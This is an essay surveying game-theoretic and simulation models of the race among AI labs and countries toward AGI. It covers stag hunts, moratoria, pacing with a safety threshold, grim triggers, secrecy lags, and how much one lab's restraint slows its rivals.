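The first revision is based on risks that racing makes worse. Learning to align AI wouldn't prevent its misuse, a preventive war by a country about to lose the race, or a gradual transfer of power to machines. Racing also undermines the safety research that is meant to make it acceptable. A test that reveals a dangerous system is of little use if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping, and if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems.

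They then lower the value of winning. The case for racing depends on the first to reach AGI being able to dominate everyone else, but that may take a very large lead, and rivals can shrink a lead by stealing or sabotaging the leader's systems. With this change, a state whose rival holds back does no better by racing than by holding back too, so racing is no longer the best choice in every case. Their last revision makes the game a stag hunt, but only by assuming that states can cooperate well enough to reduce the risks. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence, arguing that the assumptions used to justify an American race also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous.

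In every row, racing is still the better reply to a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival will race no matter what. They consider that case unrealistic, since a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too. This is an argument against assuming that a rival's choice is fixed, and it needs evidence about how rivals behave.

### Real prizes and private doubts

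The best reply is that labs are competing now for customers, investors and researchers, and the winners gain commercially even if superintelligence later causes a catastrophe that harms everyone. Grace concedes in Time that researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care a great deal about which company wins, even if the public doesn't.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries choosing between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss when AGI arrives. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that loss is smaller than what a country gains by accelerating alone, and a coordination game, like the stag hunt, if it is larger.

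Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%. Accelerating alone then gains the country 2 on average, a quarter of the difference between first and second place, so mutual restraint is stable if the danger from accelerating imposes a shared loss of more than 2. Abraham and colleagues then add the returns that AI brings in before AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, there will be nine rounds of earlier sales on average. If accelerating alone earns an extra 0.5 in each of them, it gains another 4.5, and the shared loss has to exceed 6.5, more than three times the original threshold, for restraint to be stable.

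Some firms might not want a mutual pause. In the essay's model, a lab that puts the risk at 2% and regards coming second as a mild loss of 2 expects about 2.1 if everyone races and 0 if everyone pauses, so it prefers the race. Game theorists call this deadlock. The players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* face a deadlock in each round, where they earn 2 each if both are unsafe and 1 each if both are safe. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin, so safety is better for both only if the accumulated risk of ruin is above about 13%. A company that looks only as far as the next quarter could be in a deadlock even when the race as a whole is a prisoner's dilemma.

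The race can also restart if just one lab doubts the danger. If the leader puts the risk at 20% and the follower puts it at 5%, with the payoffs of the first two tables, the follower will race whatever the leader does. The leader can predict this, and since −18 is better than −26, it races too, although it expects to be much worse off than if both had paused. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more, and Sam Altman has called it "not zero." These estimates aren't enough to tell which game they are in, because that also depends on how bad they think doom would be compared with how good winning would be. A commenter on the essay pointed out that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning very highly.

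### A moratorium between a frontrunner and a laggard

So far the two sides have been equally strong. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* asks when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve both a frontrunner and a laggard. The frontrunner's chance of winning, which depends on its lead Δ and the technological uncertainty σ, is the same whether both countries pause or both race. A country that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by *e*<sup>*B*</sup>, where

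$$B = \frac{1-s}{\sigma}$$

and *s* is the chance that a racing country's superintelligence turns out to be safe. The researchers set *s* at 0.85, partly on the basis of surveys of AI experts. A pausing country's superintelligence is always safe.

Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe costs both countries *C*. If *q* is the chance that the other country wins when both make the same choice, a country prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

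$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-B}\right)q - 1,$$

and to pause even against a racing rival when

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{B}-1\right)q - 1.$$

In the paper's winner-takes-all case, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1, so *B* is 1.5. If the lead is also 0.1, the frontrunner wins 73% of the time when both labs pause, 92% when it races alone, and 38% when only the laggard races.

| | Pauses if the other pauses | Pauses even if the other races |
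|---|---|---|
| **Frontrunner** | *C* above 0.39 | *C* above 4.31 |
| **Laggard** | *C* above 2.79 | *C* above 13.42 |

The laggard has less reason to accept a moratorium because it would probably lose under one. If a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good (*C* = 3), each country pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races. The paper calls this the world of Trust, and it is another stag hunt.

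| *C* = 3 | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontrunner pauses** | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.10, 0.25 |
| **Frontrunner races** | 0.37, −0.34 | 0.17, −0.22 |

The laggard gains very little by keeping to the moratorium, 0.27 against 0.25, so a small error in any of the estimates could lead it to race. When *C* is below 2.79, the laggard races regardless and the frontrunner does the same, which the paper calls Preemption. When *C* is above 4.31, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best response is to pause too.

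Lowering the stakes makes a moratorium easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7 while *C* stays at 3, the frontrunner pauses regardless of what the laggard does, and the laggard follows. If σ doubles to 0.2, each country pauses regardless of what the other does, because racing then improves its odds by less.

If the lead doubles to 0.2 and the other values stay the same, the laggard now races even if the frontrunner pauses. The frontrunner should still pause, because pausing gives it an expected payoff of 0.45, against 0.30 from racing. The paper calls this case Subversion. The fixed-rival assumption is true here, but racing is still a mistake because a leader that is far enough ahead can often win without taking the risk.

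A "pause" is unusually attractive in this model because a country that pauses can still win the race, and its system will be perfectly safe. It is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to the mutual pause in the earlier tables, in which nobody builds anything. According to the paper, the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, though it cites expert statements, polls and new government safety institutes as signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI.

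### When the rival is bound to deploy

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the paper behind the "suicide region," reaches a much darker conclusion. Its author, the finance scholar David Tan, compares the payoff from deploying AGI first with the payoff from coming second. If the system is safe with probability π, the first country gets a prize *V*, and it pays a cost *I* to deploy. A failure costs both countries *D*. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

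$$L = \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = -(1-\pi)D,$$

and the advantage of going first is πV − *I*. The catastrophe has cancelled out.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is 80%, and each country would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. The first country to deploy expects −130 and the second −200, so going first is better by 70 even though it has a negative expected payoff. If each country would lose 10,000 instead, the payoffs would be −1,930 and −2,000, and the gap would still be 70. A larger catastrophe therefore makes both countries worse off without giving either a reason to wait.

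The result depends on comparing going first only with letting an equally dangerous rival go first. This corresponds to the column of the stag hunt table where the rival races, and racing was the better choice there too. Tan defends this comparison by saying the model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred." Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, model countries that can still choose whether to race. If a leader's delay would cause its rival to delay too, the risk would be lower when someone deployed, and the catastrophe would no longer cancel out of the comparison.

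Tan also considers a country that thinks it is more careful than its rival. This increases its advantage from going first by *D* times the difference in their chances of safety, which Tan calls the saviour premium. If the country gives itself an 80% chance of safety and its rival 70%, the premium in the example is 100, which raises the advantage from 70 to 170. The more such a country fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to hurry. If it instead gave its rival a 90% chance of safety, the premium would be −100, and it would do better by 30 to let the rival win.

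In Tan's model, sharing the prize can remove the pressure to go first. Another way to remove it is to make whoever deploys put up a large deposit, which it loses if no independent body has certified the system as safe. This can work because only the first country would bear that cost. Verification helps while both countries are far from AGI, but near the end it could set off a sprint by showing the country that is behind that it is about to lose.

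### From states to companies

The moratorium and preemption models are both about states, and some of their numbers would change for firms. A company that comes second may lose customers and staff but not its sovereignty, so the winner's advantage should be smaller, which makes restraint easier under the moratorium model's formulas. The steady revenue in the RAND example makes restraint harder, and it probably matters more to a company than to a government. The cancellation also applies to firms if a catastrophe would hurt both equally and the rival is going to deploy anyway. The same pressure makes firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* race for a prize with negative expected value.

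There are also more than two frontier labs, and coordinating in a stag hunt gets harder with more players. Suppose a lab with the payoffs of the 20% stag hunt has four rivals, and any one rival's racing would leave it as badly off as the follower's racing did. If the lab thinks each rival is 80% likely to pause, independently of the others, there is a 59% chance that at least one will race. That is just over the 56% limit, so the lab should race even though it thinks each rival will probably pause.

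Unlike states, labs in the same jurisdiction have a government that can impose a common rule on them. In a stag hunt, the rule would mainly have to assure each lab that the others were complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would also need penalties, because a lab would gain by breaking the rule even if it were sure that nobody else would.

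## Models in which leader and follower observe and respond to each other

In a dynamic game, unlike a one-shot game, firms can observe each other and adjust their speed in response. If one firm slows down, that can lead another to do the same, even without a treaty.

### Research races before AI

Economists first used such games to study patents. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed how a tiny head start can prevent a race. Suppose a single firm would expect to profit from researching until it won the patent, but two firms would both expect to lose money if neither gave up. Suppose also that the firm that starts first always has more experience, and so a better chance of making the discovery on any given day. Eventually the leader will have enough experience to expect a profit even if the follower stays in, while the follower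 will still expect a loss and have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at the start.

A follower has a reason to stay in the race only if it can leapfrog the leader. It might do so by luck, if research has several stages and it finishes the first one sooner, or by advancing before the leader can see it. In one example, each firm can take up to two steps per period and learns of its rival's move only when the period ends. A follower two steps behind gives up, but a follower one step behind may gamble. Suppose the patent is worth 10, two steps cost 3 and one step costs 1. If the leader needs one more step and the follower needs two, the follower gives up 60% of the time and otherwise takes both steps to try for a tie. The leader takes an unnecessary second step 40% of the time to prevent the tie. As the delay in seeing the rival's moves shrinks towards zero, any firm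 that is behind drops out.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader in a race makes more effort than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found much the same in a two-stage patent race. In these models, a leader that slowed down would intensify the race by narrowing the gap. But neither firm in them can cause a catastrophe. If the leader's next advance might ruin both firms, both could slow down when the follower draws level.

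### A race with a safety threshold

In September 2026, after Amodei proposed pacing, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds.

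A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard may rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard immediately, because existing systems remain dangerous until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

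A firm's profit at any moment is

$$\pi = e^{\alpha A_{\text{own}} - \beta A_{\text{rival}}},$$

where *A* is capability. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise if they advance together. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*, and development itself costs nothing. They also ignore the harm a disaster would do to anyone else. Counting any of that harm would make restraint easier, as Fudenberg and Koh point out.

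They compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, what a firm does depends on its position:

- A follower races until it catches up.
- A leader chooses when to start waiting for it. On the safety threshold, waiting means moving at speed *g*. Above the threshold, it means pausing until either safety or the follower catches up.
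- Firms that are level move along the threshold together at speed *g*. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety reaches them, and if they are far above it, they race.

The follower races, even though the pattern is meant to produce restraint, because only the frontier creates danger in this model. A follower's speed therefore adds to its profit without adding to the risk. Catching up quickly also shortens the leader's wait, which makes the leader more willing to wait. Until the two firms are level, a follower that intends to pace behaves exactly like one that intends to race forever, so an observer who sees the leader slow down while the follower continues at full speed could easily mistake this for proof that rivals never respond.

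### Three levels of danger

Whether pacing can last depends on how the hazard compares with the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. Because the hazard may change during the race, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the changing hazard. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, the effective hazard equals it.

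A firm that slows alone from full speed to *g* loses (1 − *g*)α in profit growth. If its rival slows too, the firm regains (1 − *g*)β because the rival reduces its profits less quickly, so each firm's net loss is (1 − *g*)(α − β). These two losses are the boundaries in the paper's main theorem. The middle column gives their values when α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½.

| Effective hazard | With these values | Which pattern can be an equilibrium |
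|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

In these equilibria, firms respond to current capabilities and the safety threshold, not to the history that led to them. In the low-hazard region, a firm on the threshold does better by racing forever than by pacing, whatever its rival does, so no promise to pace can last. In the high-hazard region, a leader gains from slowing temporarily even if its rival never does, because a period without danger is worth more to it than the lead it loses.

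This second argument works only for a firm that is ahead, which can reduce the risk alone until its rival overtakes it. If two firms are level and one slows down alone, the risk stays the same because the other firm still sets the frontier.

The fixed-rival assumption matters most in the middle region. There, a lab that assumes its rival will never slow would compare the hazard with the upper boundary and race, while a lab that expects its rival to match it would use the lower boundary and pace. Either expectation can come true if both labs share it. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has the same three regions. If players must be either always safe or always unsafe, only unsafe play is stable when the maximum risk of ruin is below about 52%, only safe play is stable above about 92%, and both are stable in between.

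Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by matching it. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same α and β, only racing is possible if *g* is below 0.1, and only pacing if it is above 0.55. The effect is weaker if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold. Racing can still be an equilibrium in that case even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can, because racing firms then move away from the threshold very slowly.

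### The same slowdown against two rivals

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = ½ and an effective hazard of 0.9. Payoffs are multiples of a firm's current profit per unit of time. If two level firms on the threshold pace forever, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) = 0.5 and they face no hazard, so each expects

$$\frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)} = \frac{1}{2.5} = 0.4.$$

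If they race forever, profits grow at 1 but the hazard is 0.9, so each expects

$$\frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + 0.9} = \frac{1}{2.9} \approx 0.3448.$$

Now suppose that one firm is at the threshold and 0.10 ahead of the other. If the leader slows to speed ½ while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The value of the slowdown depends on what the follower does next.

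| Leader | Follower | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races from the start | Races | 0.3448 |
| Slows until level, then paces | Races until level, then paces | 0.3699 |
| Slows until level, then races | Races throughout | 0.3396 |

Slowing down raises the leader's payoff by about 7% if the follower will pace once it has caught up, and lowers it by about 1.5% if the follower never slows. The loss is small because the leader can go back to racing as soon as it learns that the follower won't slow down. With these numbers, a leader should try slowing down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the follower will pace, even if it thinks the attempt will probably fail.

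Society has far more at stake than the firms do. A disaster is certain eventually if both firms keep racing and never happens if both pace from the threshold, yet racing forever is worth only about 14% less to a firm than pacing forever. With *r* at 3, profits one unit of time away are worth about 5% of their value today, so a firm cares little about a disaster much later than that.

### When it is too late to wait

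The pacing pattern doesn't lead to pacing from every starting point. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values unchanged, the formulas imply that two firms that are level will pause only if the frontier is less than about 0.06 above the threshold. Beyond that, waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up growth while still bearing the risk, and both firms do better by racing. If they started at the threshold, they would exceed this limit after about 0.12 units of racing. Profit-seeking firms that would have accepted a pause early on can therefore reject one soon afterwards, even though the danger remains.

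A large lead can also prevent a slowdown. On the same assumptions, a leader on the threshold waits for its follower only if its lead is less than about 0.29. With a larger lead, it would lose ground for too long before reaching the period of mutual restraint that makes waiting worthwhile. In the moratorium model with two countries, a large lead made the frontrunner more willing to pause, because it would probably still win. The model here has no finishing line, and a leader that slows down gives up its entire lead. The two results suggest that the willingness of a leader far ahead to slow down depends on whether it can keep any of its advantage.

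If the hazard is above the upper boundary, a leader on the threshold waits no matter how large its lead is. A leader that starts above the threshold may still race briefly before it pauses, because more capability raises its profits throughout the wait. An announcement that a lab will slow down after its next model would fit this pattern, but a lab that didn't intend to slow down could make the same announcement.

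### Restraint backed by the threat of racing

In the models so far, firms respond only to their current positions. If they can also respond to earlier moves, a simple threat can hold them to a safe pace. Each firm moves at speed *g* as long as both have always done so, and races forever once either deviates. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, permanent pacing is possible if and only if both firms would rather pace forever than race forever, at every capability level they would reach. In the example, 0.4 is more than 0.3448, so the condition holds. The threat of racing helps to sustain pacing because it is credible: racing is a best response to a rival that races, even though both firms would be worse off than before.

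When the hazard is low, threats may not help. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, they race in every equilibrium, whatever promises and punishments they use.

A firm's fear of disaster can also protect its rival. If one firm pauses, the other can wait for safety to catch up instead of racing ahead of it, and has some reason to wait because a disaster would end its profits too. Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to work out a minimum payoff that a firm can secure by pausing, then use that minimum to derive a higher one. When safety advances at more than half of full speed and firms discount the future at a rate above α, the argument gives an upper limit, valid in every equilibrium, on the probability of disaster by any given date.

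But firms that cooperate don't always cooperate on safety. If *r* plus the hazard is less than α, which makes firms fairly patient, both can do better by taking turns than by keeping to a safe pace. One firm advances at full speed into danger while the other waits, and then they swap. Each tolerates the other's turn because its own will be so profitable, but people outside the two firms would have reason to object.

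### What hidden models do to restraint

A rival's threat to resume racing deters a firm only if the rival will find out soon enough what the firm has done. Labs often use their most capable models internally for some time before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore assumes, in its last part, that a new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag *L*.

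A firm that secretly leaves the agreed pace can race for *L* units of time while its rival keeps to speed *g*. By the time the rival notices and starts racing too, the cheater has built a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, and the rival cannot close it because both are now at full speed. The cheater's expected payoff is *B*(*L*), the profits from the period before its rival responds plus those from the race afterwards. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the example's other values,

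$$B(L) = \frac{1 - e^{-2.4L}}{2.4} + \frac{e^{-2.4L}}{2.9}.$$

The 2.4 in the first term is the discount rate of 3, minus 2 for the cheater's own progress, plus 0.5 for the progress of a rival at half speed, plus the hazard of 0.9. Once the rival races, its progress counts for 1 instead of 0.5, which gives 2.9.

With no lag, *B* is 0.3448, the same as mutual racing, so cheating gains nothing. As the lag grows, *B* rises towards 0.4167, which is more than the 0.4 that a firm gets by keeping to the agreed pace. Pacing can last only if *B*(*L*) is no more than 0.4, and solving for that point gives

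$$L^* = \frac{1}{2.4}\ln\!\left(\frac{1/2.4 - 1/2.9}{1/2.4 - 0.4}\right) \approx 0.61.$$

At this limit, a cheater would have a hidden lead of about 0.30 when its rival found out. Its profits in the race that followed would be about 36% higher than if the two firms had been level at the cheater's capability. Repeating the calculation for other hazards shows how quickly the limit changes.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
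|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

An agreement can withstand more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous. Once the hazard reaches 1, neither firm wants to leave the threshold, even if nobody would ever notice. When the hazard is below 1, two firms that both want to pace may fail to do so solely because each can hide its progress for too long. Even when the hazard is above 1, tied firms may still race, since neither can lower the risk by slowing down while the other races.

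A lag of 0.61 can't be converted into months, because the example isn't fitted to the AI industry. One unit of time is how long a racing firm would take to multiply its profits by about seven if its rival stood still. If that took a year, the 0.61 limit would be about seven months, but firms in the example would then care almost nothing about profits more than a year away.

The result gives a firm that wants restraint a selfish reason to show its rivals what it is building, for example by letting embedded evaluators report on its internal models. The firm also has reason to want the same disclosure from its rivals, because publishing only its own progress doesn't remove its temptation to respond to a rival's secret sprint.

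### When a firm can't restart

Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh had published a more pessimistic companion model, *Racing to Ruin*. In it, each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and a firm that has stopped can never restart. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier further, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. Stopping in this model is closer to dismantling a lab's research programme than to postponing a training run, so stopping first is a much bigger gamble.

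If firms see each other's decisions immediately, they do stop. The argument works backwards from the point at which a firm would choose to stop if its rival had just stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and follow, so neither has reason to go further. They may still stop later than they should. In one of the paper's examples, capability raises the value of the market and firms also compete for their share of it. A firm whose rival had stayed at the starting level would stop at a capability of about 1.9. With two competing firms, there is an equilibrium in which both go on to about 3.5, where the hazard is nearly twice as high. So competition can push capability well past the point where one firm alone would stop, even if both firms are rational and fully informed.

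The problem is worse if a firm learns only after a random lag that its rival has stopped. During the lag, the firm that stopped loses business to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues. If the average lag is too long, stopping first is never worthwhile against a rival that races until it sees a stop, and both firms may race until disaster. With a discount rate of 0.1, a hazard of 1, an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.25, this can happen when the average lag is more than 15 units of time. With shorter lags, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping. But each firm would like the other to stop first, so the frontier still overshoots, by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the lag does.

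### Trust and partial transparency

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm isn't sure its rival is rational. The rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever it sees. This puts the fixed-rival assumption inside the model as a probability. In the same example with an average lag of 2, there are three cases:

- If each firm thinks its rival is less than about 9% likely to be rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
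- Between about 9% and 17%, the firms might both stop immediately or both race to disaster.
- Above about 17%, two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance of this falls roughly with the square of the odds that a rival is rational.

These percentages are low because, in this example, stopping together is worth 10 times current profit, while racing forever is worth only about 1.2 times. If the gap were smaller, firms would need more trust to stop. Still, the calculation shows why a firm can't justify racing just by pointing to one rival that might be reckless.

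Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, concluded from the paper that any slowdown would need a system for sharing information transparently. That is right if the information arrives fast enough, but a little more transparency can make things worse. Firms can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news helps a firm that stops first, because its rival will respond sooner. But it also means that a firm loses less if it breaks an agreement to stop together and races on until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

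Suppose each firm thinks its rival is 8% likely to be rational. If each observes the other's actions with an average lag of 3 units, the two can stop together on an agreed date. If the lag falls to 1, waiting for proof that the rival has stopped becomes too tempting, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it falls to half a unit, a firm can risk stopping first because its rival will find out soon enough, and rational firms will probably avoid racing forever if trust is high enough relative to the new threshold. For labs that trust each other very little, a monitoring system only somewhat better than none could therefore remove the one kind of agreement they had, which was to stop together on a set date.

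### Two firms, steady progress and a known risk

Both models have two firms. The argument that firms that can see each other will stop by a certain point also holds for more than two firms, as Fudenberg and Koh note, but only if every firm is known to be rational. In the pacing model, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so if a third lab raced regardless, the other two would soon be giving up profits without making anyone safer.

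Progress in these models is also perfectly steady, so a firm that sees its rival jump ahead knows that the rival has broken the agreed pace. In real research, a lab might jump ahead because of a lucky discovery, or break the agreed pace and claim it had been lucky. A grim trigger would then start a permanent race even when the jump was an accident, while a more forgiving rule would let labs cheat and call it luck.

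The follower in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* advances only by its own efforts and is harmless until it takes the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) drops both assumptions in a simulation of a leader and follower. Its follower also learns from the leader, so the leader's progress helps determine how soon the follower catches up. And because the follower's safety practices lag behind, its systems can also cause a catastrophe. If AI works this way, letting a less careful follower catch up carries a risk, and a leader might reasonably want to know how the follower handles safety before waiting for it. Hidden models may also be more dangerous than the lag calculation assumes. That calculation treats a system as dangerous only after deployment, but an internal model could cause harm before anyone outside the lab knew it existed.

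In the pacing model, safety advances by itself, at the same speed whether firms race or pause. But a lab might use a slowdown to move researchers to safety work, which would raise *g* and make pacing easier to sustain. Or, if safety researchers need new models to study, a long pause would lower *g* and could push the firms towards the region where only racing is possible.

Finally, the model assumes that both firms know where the safety threshold is and how large the hazard is above it. Real labs know neither, and here too a single lab that doubts the danger can restart the race. In the example, a firm that estimated the constant hazard at 0.4 instead of 0.9 would value racing at about 0.417, more than the 0.4 it could get from pacing. Only better evidence of the danger could persuade it to pace.

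## A simulation of what one lab's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, published by the economist Li Gan in November 2026, estimates how much rivals slow down when one lab does. When one of Gan's three simulated labs cuts its capability research almost to zero, the other two slow down somewhat. The risk of catastrophe falls about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule that limits every lab's speed.

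### How the simulation works

The labs race through what forecasters call a takeoff period. It begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research. It always uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

In the simulation, computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its speed. A lab that cuts the share of its computing power used for research from 50% to 25% therefore finishes only four months later, in month 22 instead of month 18.

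Running powerful systems adds risk every month, and training stronger ones adds risk with every advance. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. Slowing down gives this knowledge more time to build up, but it also adds months of running dangerous systems. Gan sums the danger over the whole period into a cumulative hazard *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>, so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 75%.

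A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π for commercial leadership. Arriving early helps a lab win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by *e*<sup>κ</sup>. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a lab that arrives a year before both of its rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

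With *N* labs, the expected payoff of lab *n* is

$$U_n = e^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_m H(x_m)} \times e^{-rT(x_n)} \times (B + \Pi p_n),$$

where *x* is a lab's research share, *T* its arrival date, *p* its chance of winning the prize, and *r* the discount rate, 0.25% a month. The payoff is the chance that everyone survives, times a discount for arriving late, times the value of the business plus the expected prize.

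### How much safety a month of delay must buy

Let *V* be the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if all labs take one month longer. At racing speed, *V* is 0.083, or 8.3%, so the first month of delay lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. Each further month reduces the hazard by less. Labs therefore slow down until *V* falls to their hurdle, Gan's term for the lowest value at which waiting is still worthwhile for them.

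Under a common rule, all labs wait together. They gain *V* in safety and lose *r* because their profits arrive later. No lab falls behind, so each lab's chance of winning the prize stays the same. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if *V* exceeds *r*.

Now suppose that each lab decides for itself, but a lottery awards the prize, so speed doesn't help a lab win it. A lab that waits alone still loses *r*, but only its own systems become safer, and they account for one *N*th of the hazard. Waiting is worthwhile if *V*/*N* is at least *r*, so the hurdle is *Nr*. The hurdle is higher because of a hazard externality, meaning that part of the risk from a lab's speed falls on others and the lab doesn't count it.

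In a race, waiting also costs a lab some of its chance of the prize. Suppose there are three labs, each business is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3. Each lab then expects 2 if there is no catastrophe. If one of them waits a month, its chance of winning drops from 33.3% to 31.7%, which costs it 0.05, or 2.5% of what it expected. In general this loss is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here one half. The lab waits if

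$$\frac{V}{N} \ge r + \frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}, \quad\text{which means}\quad V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

| Who decides | Hurdle | With three labs |
|---|---|---|
| All labs, under a common rule | *r* | 0.25% a month |
| Each lab, with no contest for the prize | *Nr* | 0.75% a month |
| Each lab, in a race | *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π | 8.3% a month |

So a racing lab won't wait another month unless doing so removes 33 times as much hazard as the labs would jointly require.

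### Racing compared with a common rule

| Arrangement | Share spent on research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Even at a 0.06% share of computing power, research continues, because the total grows rapidly. After 69 months of doubling every six months, computing power has grown almost 2,900-fold, and 0.06% of it is more than three times what a racing lab used for research at the start. The result depends on that growth continuing for almost six years while the labs hold back.

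The common rule in the table maximizes the labs' joint payoff. That payoff excludes the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would justify more caution, and the benefit customers would get from better AI, which would justify less.

It also assumes that no outsider catches up. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. For a rule that bound only American labs, the 47% in the last row may therefore be a better guide than the 6% above it.

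Adding competitors makes the race more dangerous. Two racing labs spend 11% on research and face a 53% risk, while four or five labs spend the maximum of 95% and face an 81% risk. In these figures, the total danger at any given speed stays the same as labs join. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may race less hard in response, but the total risk still rises with each addition in Gan's calculations for one to five labs.

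The contest accounts for 7.5 of the 8 percentage points between the racing hurdle and the common rule's hurdle, and the hazard externality for only 0.5. But these figures understate the externality's effect on risk. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule. If Gan instead removes the externality first, by making each lab count all the hazard its own research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in risk. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it creates will accept three times as much hazard for the same improvement in its odds.

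### One lab slows down alone

Gan then holds one lab at a lower research share and lets the other two choose their best response.

| Lab's research share | Rivals' share | Risk | Risk if all did the same | Part of the common rule's gain | Lab's own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% | −21% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% | −4% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% | −2% |

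In the first row, the rivals cut their research from 50% to 35%, but finish only about two months later than they otherwise would. Most of the fall in risk comes from the restrained lab itself. By the model's formulas, the risk would still have fallen to about 61% if the rivals had stayed at 50%, and their response lowers it by only another four points. The fixed-rival assumption is false in this simulation, but a lab that believed it would only slightly underestimate how much its restraint could lower the risk.

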